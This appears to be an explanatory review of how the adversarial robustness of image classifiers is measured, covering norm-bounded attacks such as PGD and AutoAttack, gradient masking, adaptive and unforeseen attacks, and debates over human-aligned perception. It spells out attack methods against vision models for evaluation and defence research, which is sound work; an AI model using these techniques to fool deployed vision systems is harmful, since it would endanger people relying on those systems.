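# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of image classifiers beyond norm-bounded attacks

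## How robustness is measured within a norm bound

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture's pixels can make such a network output a wrong label, even when a person sees no difference between the two pictures. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the procedure that finds it is called an attack. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label under attack. It matters for the security of systems that rely on cameras, such as face recognition and self-driving cars. Researchers also study it because adversarial examples show differences between how networks and people recognise things.

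Any test of robustness has to specify a threat model, which defines what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the classifier. Most work in the field assumes an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and may alter every pixel, as long as the size of the change, measured by a mathematical norm, stays below a limit ε (epsilon). These attacks are called norm-bounded. Most tests use CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of tiny photographs, or ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes at much higher resolution.

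### Images, gradients and norms

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, or vector, x. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so x has 3,072 entries, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. An ImageNet image at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 entries. The classifier f, with internal weights θ, computes a probability for each class from x. The loss function L is larger when the classifier gives less probability to the true label y. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to increase it, guided by the input gradient ∇ₓL. Each entry of this vector gives how quickly the loss changes as the corresponding entry of x increases slightly.

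Researchers commonly use three norms to measure the size of a change δ (delta). The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length √(Σδᵢ²), and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|δᵢ|. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses reference limits of 8/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255, 3.0 and 40 for ImageNet. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight steps of brightness.

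These limits allow quite different sets of changes. If an attacker moves every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the most the L∞ limit allows, the L2 norm of the change is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is three and a half times the L2 limit. Its L1 norm is about 96, eight times the L1 limit. If the attacker instead changes a single value by 0.5, the change satisfies the L2 and L1 limits but is almost sixteen times the L∞ limit. Neither the L∞ set nor the L2 set contains the other, so a good score in one norm does not guarantee a good score in another.

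### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard way to search inside the limit is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L∞ bound, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the repeated step in essentially this form:

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ) )

Here α is the step size, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry. If an entry of δ leaves the range from −ε to ε, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest end. For example, if a colour value starts at level 100 of 255 with its entry of δ at zero, α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, and its gradient stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and then the projection holds it at 108. The method can ignore the gradient's magnitudes because an L∞ limit lets each entry change by up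 to ε independently of the others, and for small changes the loss rises most when every entry changes by the full ε in the direction of its gradient. The one-step version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence by training the network on attacked images, which the trainer generates afresh as the weights change. The objective is a minimum over a maximum:

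min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

E is the average over training images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which no one can solve exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates it with a few PGD steps. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of size 2/255 and estimate that each training iteration takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

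Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after a given attack. A snapshot of RobustBench's leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, from about the end of 2020 lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% robust accuracy under attack at 8/255. The adversarially trained network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

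### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

A published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the accuracy that would remain against the best possible attack within the norm bound. A successful attack produces an actual adversarial example, which proves that the classifier is not robust on that image. When an attack fails, the image is counted as robust, even though the search may have missed an adversarial example within the bound. Suppose an attack leaves 620 of 1,000 test images correctly classified, for a robust accuracy of 62%. If another attack then breaks 30 of those 620, the figure drops to 59%, and no further attack can raise it.

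How loose the bound is depends on the attack. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, test four adversarially trained ImageNet models on the same 1,000 images with both 100-step PGD and a stronger test, AutoAttack. Accuracy is lower under AutoAttack, falling from 46.5% to 42.2% for the least robust model and from 63.9% to 62.3% for the most robust. The gap can be much wider for less familiar threat models. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces a sparse attack, which may change only a few pixels but by any amount. It shows six ImageNet images on which the new attack succeeds every time and two other attacks fail every time, when up to 50 of 50,176 pixels may be changed. Six illustrations don't establish a success rate, but testing with only the other two attacks would have counted all six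 images as robust.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is the field's answer to weak testing. It combines four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) sets out:

- Auto-PGD, a PGD variant that tunes its own step size, with the usual cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that compares the scores of different classes.
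- Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and searches by trial and error.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The attacks' settings are fixed, so a defence's developer cannot weaken the test by choosing a poor step size, even by accident. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that many models that had looked reliable scored much lower when Croce and Hein re-tested them.

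RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, and it ranks models separately for each dataset and norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) admits only models that satisfy certain restrictions, which are meant to keep out defences that disable gradient-based attacks without making the model more robust. It also flags entries whose scores may be unreliable and invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks.

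### Gradient masking, adaptive attacks and randomness

Such defences exhibit gradient masking, meaning that their gradients do not help an attacker find adversarial examples even though these exist nearby. For example, a defence might round every colour value to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels before passing it to the network. A tiny change to a value almost never changes the rounded result, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. Yet the levels are 17/255 apart, so a change of 8/255 can push almost any value to a neighbouring level. The network is still fragile, but a naive PGD test would make it appear perfectly robust.

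*Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) checks for gradient masking with a checklist that goes back to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in 2018. Three of the warning signs are that a single-step attack beats an iterative one, that attackers without access to the model do better than attackers with it, and that a larger ε does not make the attack stronger. None of these should happen when the attack's search is working. With a large enough ε, for instance, the attacker could replace the whole image. Passing the checklist is weaker evidence than failing it, since a defence may mislead an attack only partly. An automatic check in *Auto-ART* (2026) caught 11 of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients, though with so few cases the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 64% to 100%.

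The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for the particular defence. Against the rounding defence, the attacker can compute gradients as if the rounding step were absent and then try the resulting image on the full system. If a defence uses a detector to reject suspicious images, the attacker can add the detector's output to the loss and search for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Carlini and colleagues recommended adaptive attacks in 2019, along with using several kinds of attack and checking that each has converged.

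However, adaptive evaluations take skilled labour, and RobustBench's maintainers call them very time-consuming and impossible to standardise. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries, and inventors are not always the best people to break their own work. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that many defences failed even though their inventors had attempted adaptive tests. The Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence of 2024 later failed in a similar way.

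Attacks must also be adapted to defences that use randomness. If a defence adds fresh noise to every image, a gradient computed for one draw of the noise may mislead the attacker about the next. Three draws might give gradients of +3, +2 and −1 for the same pixel. An attacker who used only the last would wrongly darken the pixel, while one who used the average, about +1.3, would brighten it. This averaging, done over many draws, is called expectation over transformation (EoT).

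*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) reports how much expectation over transformation (EoT) changes measured robustness. Putting random noise and an edge-preserving filter in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 36.5% under a plain L∞ attack, but only to 18.9% when the attack used EoT. The same kind of preprocessing raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 58.28% to 67.24%, or to 62.36% with EoT. More than half of the apparent nine-point gain therefore came from noise making the attack without EoT less effective, and the remaining four points are again an upper bound on the real gain.

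### Current scores

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 adversarially trained models that RobustBench listed in July 2026. The table gives the top entry in each category and, for comparison, the best clean accuracy of any ordinary model.

| Dataset and limit | Best robust accuracy | Same model, clean images | Best ordinary model, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
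| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

All four records belong to MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after adversarial training. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) inserts operators that suppress small variations in the network's internal features. This raised the CIFAR-10 record by about 1.6 points from 73.71% and the ImageNet record by about 2.6 points from 59.56%. These gains are no larger than some of the differences between PGD and AutoAttack results on a single model, so the ranking of the top models means little unless the attack is strong.

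The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, and its ImageNet record is not the highest published figure. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model of about a billion parameters that reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same 4/255, and 83.9% on clean images. They used more than a billion training images from the web, whereas earlier work had mostly used the 1.3 million images of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computation is used. They attribute this ceiling partly to attacked images that no longer match their original label.

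Robust models still have lower ordinary accuracy. The table's last column compares them with the best ordinary models, which is harsh because those often use different architectures. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related architecture and found the robust models less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 in L∞ and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

### What audits of the tests have found

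Recent audits suggest that AutoAttack is a good test for L∞ but less dependable for other norms. Scionis and colleagues ran a pool of attacks on 30 robust models and recorded, for each image, the smallest change that any attack found to fool the model. They then scored AutoAttack against these best-known results over the whole range of ε, with 100% for a perfect match. In L∞, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.9% on every model. Its lowest score was 93.7% in L2 and 93.6% in L1. The best-known results come only from existing attacks, so even smaller changes may fool the models.

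A separate problem is that a ranking at one value of ε may not hold at another, because accuracy falls at different rates in different models as ε grows, and the curves can cross. In the same audit, moving ε away from RobustBench's reference value shifted 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models by at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models by at least two places in the L∞ ranking. A claim that one model is more robust than another therefore needs to include the ε tested, or preferably the whole curve of accuracy against ε.

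Differences between software implementations of the same attack can also cause errors. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) benchmarked 102 attacks. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of Auto-PGD reached 90.9% of the best-known result, while another's reached only 26%. They trace such discrepancies to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A researcher who picked the wrong library could report a fragile model as robust without making any conceptual mistake.

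An L1 bound limits the total change to an image but not how the attacker spreads it. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, added a cap on the change to any single value. In 18 tests on ordinary models, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the largest single change typically shrank by 80%. Attacks that respected the cap throughout the search had success rates up to 88 percentage points higher than attacks clipped to it afterwards.

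### Changes outside the bound

Better attacks and software can make a norm-bounded score more accurate, but the score still covers only changes within the bound. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by 20/255 changes pixel values by 2.5 times the L∞ limit, yet a person would still recognise the object at once. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can turn a black value beside a sharp edge white, a change almost 32 times the limit. Rotation, fog and a sticker on the object also produce changes beyond the limit. Real attackers have no reason to avoid such changes, and the top score in the CIFAR-10 table, 75.28%, guarantees nothing about accuracy under them. It also doesn't show which image features the model relies on, or whether people would find the images it misclassifies hard too.

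## Four views of what a robustness test should show

Researchers broadly agree that a classifier's score against norm-bounded attacks leaves many questions about its robustness open, but they disagree about what other evidence is needed. Some still treat norm-bounded attacks as the main test because no other threat model is as precise. Others want every defence tested against kinds of attack that its developers did not prepare for. Researchers interested in human vision ask whether the changes that fool a classifier would also affect people. Those who specialise in breaking defences trust only the results of long, skilled attempts to break them. Many researchers hold more than one of these views. Nicholas Carlini, for instance, has co-written leading arguments for both norm bounds and adaptive attacks.

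### The norm bound as a yardstick

The main argument for norm bounds is that they make robustness claims testable. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that a scientific claim must be falsifiable. If a developer says only that a classifier is "robust", nobody can tell what would refute this. An attacker with no limits could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. If the developer claims 62% accuracy against every change of up to 8/255 in L∞, a stronger attack within that limit can prove the figure wrong. Carlini and colleagues add that attackers must stay within the stated limit to refute a claim. If a developer claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a larger change doesn't refute the claim, though it may show that the defence has little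 practical use.

A norm bound also gives the tester a definite space to search, which matters for rare failures. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of telling them apart, but an attacker who looks for the failure may find it.

Supporters of norm-bounded tests treat them as a minimum requirement for robustness, not a full account of it. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited" and accept that success against it implies nothing about more realistic threats. *RobustBench* describes robustness to small norm-bounded changes as "necessary but not sufficient". Supporters argue that a model that fails this small test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones, since a realistic attacker who can make every small change and many larger ones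 can defeat any model that small changes defeat. The inference is weaker when the attacker cannot set pixel values directly. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign, for example, cannot control the pixels that show the street behind it.

RobustBench was still the most widely used standardised robustness benchmark in July 2026, according to Bunzel, and its supporters have a new argument from recent experience with language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare image classifiers with the large language models behind chatbots. Attackers of language models may usually type anything, and they succeed if the model produces "harmful" text, which nobody can define formally. Rando and colleagues argue that this makes defences very hard to compare, and they note that people still find better attacks than automatic searches do. For scientific understanding, they recommend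 narrow, formal problems like the norm bound. That problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and they see little hope for the broader ones if researchers cannot make progress on problems of this kind. They also present the opposing view that researchers have moved on from a toy problem to the real one.

The norm bound would lose its value as a measure of robustness if some model failed on small pixel changes but withstood everything a realistic attacker could do. It would also lose value if training for a better norm-bounded score made models worse against other attacks. There is some evidence of this second problem. Kang and colleagues found that very strong L∞ training raised the L∞ score but lowered the average score against other attacks.

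### Attacks the defence was not built for

Real attackers rarely have a reason to keep their changes small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need changes that people cannot see, and were unable to find a compelling one. The attackers they did find plausible face quite different limits:

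- Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or add a large border, because the viewers are on the streamer's side.
- Someone whose face is on a list of banned visitors needs a disguise that doesn't alarm the guards, but it can resemble any person at all.
- A spammer can design an image from scratch, as long as it delivers the advertisement.
- A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its face-recognition camera.

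Papers on norm-bounded defences often give the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that this attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway.

An attacker may not need to alter an image, because they can submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier by lowering accuracy on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues therefore recommend treating any loss of ordinary accuracy as a loss of security. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow disagrees in a passage of his own. He argues that some errors are easier for attackers to find and repeat than others, and that developers should weigh ordinary accuracy against robust accuracy by estimating how often attackers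 will be present.

The records in the table of current scores give an example of such an estimate. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model is right on 99.50% of clean images, and we can reasonably assume it is wrong on every attacked image. The top robust model is right on 93.6% of clean images and at most 75.28% of attacked ones. The robust model therefore makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. The same calculation for ImageNet gives about 16%. Few applications face norm-bounded attacks that often, though a single error can do much more harm when an attacker has chosen it.

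Researchers first adopted the norm bound because it was convenient. If a picture shows a cat, every picture very close to it presumably does too, so a tester can label millions of new images without asking anyone. Gilmer and colleagues recall that Goodfellow and others proposed it as a toy problem, hoping that its solutions would also work elsewhere. Instead, the best solutions came from training directly against norm-bounded attacks, and they did not seem to generalise. Gilmer and colleagues tested a well-known model for handwritten digits that no one had managed to break within its L∞ limit. When they altered only the background, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing random lines across the image also fooled it, after a median of six tries. The model's developers had never claimed that it would withstand such changes, but the results show that its robustness within the norm bound implied little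 about its robustness to other attacks.

Gilmer and colleagues suggest collecting families of changes that preserve an image's content and keeping some of them out of training, to test how a defence handles unfamiliar changes. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built such a test from attacks like artificial fog and snow, which an optimiser adjusts to fool the model. They define an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer does not know about and that leaves the image's true label unchanged. They argue for testing with such attacks because attackers adapt. Online advertisers, for instance, alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) accepts that simplified problems help drive progress, but warns against concentrating too heavily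 on any one of them, and recommends work on visible attacks and on attacks whose details the defender does not know beforehand.

This approach can refute a claim of general robustness with one successful unforeseen attack, but it cannot confirm the claim, because a model that survives many attacks may still fail against the next. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their suite is not exhaustive. They also ask developers not to train on its attacks, since published attacks stay unforeseen only if developers follow that rule. The case for separate suites would weaken if norm-bounded scores turned out to predict a model's results on unfamiliar attacks, because the extra tests would add little.

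### Human perception as the standard

A norm bound limits the size of a change but not where in the image it occurs. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, argue that location matters too. People recognise an animal largely by its face, and a car by its wheels and front. They may overlook a background pattern that changes a classifier's answer, or dismiss it as noise. An attack that has to distort a monkey's face also makes the monkey harder for people to recognise, so the attack is easier to detect and less useful. Linsley and colleagues therefore want successful attacks to require "large and detectable changes to the object features that humans find diagnostic".

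Linsley and colleagues measure the two parts of this goal separately. Perturbation tolerance is the average L2 size of the smallest change they can find that alters the classifier's answer. Adversarial alignment is the rank correlation between the location of that change and a map of the regions that people find important for recognising the object. Both measures are needed because one can rise while the other falls. Among the networks they tested, the more accurate ones tended to tolerate larger changes but have lower alignment.

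"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" (2019) also makes a link with human vision. It gives measuring progress towards human-level abilities as one reason to study robustness. A classifier can match people on ordinary photographs and still drop to random guessing after changes that would hardly trouble a person. The paper adds that some adversarial examples appear to fool people who have very little time to look.

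In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) make the stronger claim that classifiers cannot become robust until their categories are more like human ones. They consider every possible image that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, including patterns of noise that no camera would record. They estimate that natural photographs of cats vary in only about 20 independent ways, while the images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently labels "cat" vary in nearly all 3,072 dimensions of the image space. These images fill so much of the space that any image is likely to lie close to one the network would label a cat.

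A simplified model makes this reasoning more precise. It replaces the network's category with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that extends in d of the D dimensions of the space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then approximately

(D − d)/6 + a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size.

Each dimension in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds an average of 1/6 to the squared distance, because that is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all of them. This explains why higher-dimensional categories should make a network more fragile, but not how fragile real networks are. An L∞ change of 8/255 covers a squared distance of at most about 3, so most random points in the simplified model would still be too far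 away for an attacker to reach.

Salvatore and colleagues predicted that networks with higher robust accuracy would have lower-dimensional categories, and the 18 networks they compared fit the prediction. A network with high robust accuracy and very high-dimensional categories would be strong evidence against their claim. The correlation alone does not establish that high dimensionality causes fragility, since adversarial training might reduce both independently.

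The proposal from Linsley and colleagues can be tested more directly, by checking whether people can recognise the objects in attacked images. Their alignment score measures where an attack falls, and they infer that an attack on the right regions will also affect people. If people could still recognise the objects easily, high alignment would offer no protection.

### Sustained adaptive attack

The argument for relying on adaptive attacks is based on the history of failed defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Hardly any new defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, but about a third did by 2018 and nearly all did by 2020, so the remaining problem was the quality of the tests. Researchers often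 tested a new defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without considering how to adapt it.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences, but no single strategy would have worked on all of them. They conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so their results don't give a failure rate for defences in general. However, they reported on every defence they initially selected, so they didn't leave out the ones that were hard to break.

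A failed attack never proves a model robust, so Carlini and colleagues argue that the only good evidence of robustness is the failure of people who have tried as hard as they can to break the defence. They tell inventors to do their best to prove their own defence ineffective once it is finished.

On this view, resemblance to human vision can suggest ideas for a defence but cannot show that it works. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a defence that combines a network's predictions for several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. An adaptive attack reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. The defence's inventors had found that when they altered a blank image to make the model more likely to classify it as a "cat", cat-like features appeared, as they do with many robust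 models. This also seemed to rule out gradient masking, since the changes to the image were clearly meaningful. Zhang and colleagues conclude that arguments from human vision or interpretability are "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness".

Adaptive attacks can go wrong too. The attack in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report had a bug that allowed changes up to ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort, who had co-invented the defence, found the mistake, and the corrected attack still broke the defence. A successful attack is therefore conclusive only once someone has checked that the altered images meet the attack's constraints. When an attack fails, it is harder to decide how much effort is enough, and supporters of adaptive attacks have no fixed answer.

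Their position would weaken if a fixed, automatic test matched the specialists on new kinds of defence. AutoAttack's near-perfect L∞ scores in the audit by Scionis and colleagues suggest that this may already be close to true for adversarially trained models. The failures that Tramèr and Zhang describe mostly involve more unusual defences. Human likeness would deserve more weight as evidence if some measure of it correctly predicted in advance which new defences would survive attack.

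### Where the views are compatible

Much of this disagreement is about emphasis. Every robustness test needs a set of permitted changes, a way of searching that set, and a way to decide which answers are wrong. Norm bounds and unforeseen attacks define different sets of permitted changes. Adaptive attack is a standard for the search. Researchers can apply it to any set of changes, although Tramèr and colleagues applied it only to norm-bounded ones. People can judge whether an altered image still shows what it originally did. A tester could adapt an artificial-fog attack to a particular defence and then ask people whether they can still recognise the objects.

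Researchers already combine the views. Carlini and colleagues advise that developers who claim general robustness also test rotations, common image corruptions and random noise, without training on them. Salvatore and colleagues measure robustness with AutoAttack within a norm bound, even though their argument is about human perception. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, helped break the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence.

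Gilmer and colleagues consider accuracy on held-out transformations more reliable than worst-case estimates, because later attacks have so often proved those estimates wrong. This conflicts with the view of Carlini and colleagues that tests with non-adaptive attacks have "very limited utility". The better method depends on the claim being tested. Held-out transformations give a repeatable measure of how well a model handles accidents and unskilled attackers. If the claim concerns an attacker who knows the model, passing such a test is weak evidence, because that attacker can search for inputs the model handles worse.

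### Where the views part

Every robustness score depends on the assumption that an altered image should keep its original label. *RobustBench* relies on limits small enough for this to be true. Gilmer and colleagues object that norms are a poor guide to what people see, since two images at the same L2 distance from an original can look almost identical to it or badly damaged. The goal that Linsley and colleagues propose also complicates this assumption, because if an attack distorts the features that people rely on, people may no longer agree on the label, and the classifier's new answer may not be a mistake.

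The views also differ on whether robustness to one kind of attack carries over to others. *RobustBench* cites studies in which norm-bounded robustness helped against unseen changes, while Gilmer and colleagues say that the best norm-bounded defences do not seem to generalise. If robustness carries over, a precise test on a small set of changes can stand in for a much wider one; otherwise, a leaderboard based on that test ranks models only by their robustness to those changes.

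People can interpret attacks restricted to chosen spatial frequencies in different ways. Spatial frequency measures how finely a pattern varies across an image, so coarse shapes have low frequencies and fine textures have high ones. To supporters of the norm bound, a frequency test can locate a weakness but cannot reveal a new one, because an unrestricted attack within the same bound could already make the same changes. Someone concerned with unforeseen attacks might use the test to check a defence against changes that were absent from its training. Someone concerned with human perception might use it to find out whether a model depends on fine textures that people would ignore.

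Finally, the views differ on whether human likeness and robustness imply each other. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a robust classifier must have categories closer to human ones. Zhang and colleagues deny that human-like gradients guarantee robustness. Both can be right, because a property that every robust model has may also occur in fragile ones. Linsley and colleagues include human likeness in their definition of robustness, so a classifier could withstand large changes and still not meet that definition if the attacks that succeed alter only the background. The three groups also measure different things: the dimensions of a category, the appearance of gradients and the location of successful attacks. A model could resemble people in one of these respects but not the others.

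## Which altered images should keep their label

Robustness tests assume that an attacked picture of a horse still shows a horse, and norm bounds are meant to make that assumption safe. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes norms as a way to propagate labels from one image to its neighbours, and notes that some norms do this better than others.

His example uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits stored as 784-pixel (28 × 28) greyscale images. One 7 and one 9 in the dataset differ in only 91 pixels, and the L2 distance between them is 3.21. If random noise moves every pixel of the 7 up or down by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the L2 distance is 8.4, yet the digit stays readable. An L2 bound that allows the noisy 7 would therefore also allow the 9. The L∞ norm does better here, because the L∞ distance from the original 7 is 0.3 for the noisy 7 and 0.996 for the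 9.

### Where norms and human judgement disagree

Ideally, a bound would allow every altered image that people find similar to the original, and no others. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue that the usual norms exclude some similar images and allow some dissimilar ones. When a bound excludes harmless changes, attackers can use those changes against a model that never trained on them. When it allows changes that alter the object, adversarial training teaches the model to give answers that people would consider wrong.

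A norm bound can be too narrow, excluding slightly rotated or shifted images that should keep their label. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 pictures, a dog and a horse, that another group had slightly rotated and shifted to fool a network. Both animals are still easy to recognise, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83, about 30 times the usual limit of 0.5. The largest single change, which is the L∞ distance, was at least 0.87, also about 30 times the usual limit of 8/255.

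Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, with 399 people in total, to test whether a bound can also be too wide. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to fool both the network and people. Each participant was in only one group, so nobody could recognise an altered image from having seen the original.

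To make the digits meant to fool people, a member of the team edited images by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's output. For the CIFAR-10 images, the researchers used a program guided by structural similarity (SSIM), a formula intended to match people's judgements of image quality. The program kept SSIM high when the image was supposed to stay recognisable and low when it was supposed to mislead people. The table shows how often participants chose the original label.

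| Norm, dataset and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (number of changed pixels), MNIST, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People who saw the hand-edited digits were almost as confident as those who saw the originals, so most of them probably saw a clear image of a different digit. Confidence fell sharply for the CIFAR-10 images, which suggests many had become hard to make out.

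The CIFAR-10 changes were much larger than today's benchmarks allow. A change of 0.1 is about three times the usual L∞ limit of 8/255, and an L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual one. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people. Their study shows that a norm bound does not automatically preserve labels, but it leaves open whether 8/255 is small enough to do so.

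They also found that SSIM would be a poor replacement for the norms. SSIM gives the original and rotated horse pictures a similarity of only 0.36 out of 1. Swapping one actor's face for another's gave a similarity of 0.95, higher than the 0.87 from adding noise to the original photograph.

### Models that ignore real changes

A model can also fail by keeping its answer when the object has changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls an image that exploits this an invariance adversarial example. The image lies within the norm bound, and people give it a new label, but the model still gives the old one. The same five researchers had described the problem a year earlier in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019). With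 an ordinary adversarial example, the model changes its answer and people do not.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of ε can prevent both failures if the norm does not match human judgement. Suppose that changing 20 pixels can turn a particular 3 into a 5, while a harmless pattern of specks changes 60. A model that keeps its label only for changes of up to 15 pixels may still misclassify the speckled 3, but one that keeps its label for every change of up to 60 pixels must call the new 5 a 3.

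A better measure of distance could avoid this conflict, but a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would place every image of a 3 closer to every other 3 than to any other digit. We could then classify any new image correctly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled example.

To see whether real models ignore changes of this kind, Tramèr and colleagues made altered MNIST digits without reference to any model:

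1. They took a test digit and searched the training set for images of other digits.
2. They rotated and shifted those images slightly and picked the one closest to the test digit.
3. For the L∞ attack, they moved the test digit's pixels towards that image as far as the limit allowed. For the L0 attack, they grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied over only some of the clusters, to keep the change small.

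They made 100 images this way for each attack and edited others by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it gave it the same new label. The L0 attack succeeded on 55 of its 100 images, changing about 26 pixels on average in those 55. The automatic L∞ attack succeeded on 21% of images at a limit of 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4. Editing by hand raised the rate at 0.4 to 88%.

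The researchers then tested several models on the digits whose label had changed. At the 0.3 limit, an undefended network matched the human labels on 33% of them, while a network adversarially trained at that limit matched none. At 0.4, the undefended network matched 51%, and a defence called Binary-ABS, which has a conventional robust accuracy of 60% at this limit, matched 8%. The 0.3 figures are based on few images, since only about a fifth of the automatic attempts had worked. But the team also trained a series of networks at increasing limits, and agreement with the human labels fell as the limit rose. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse on these images than the undefended one.

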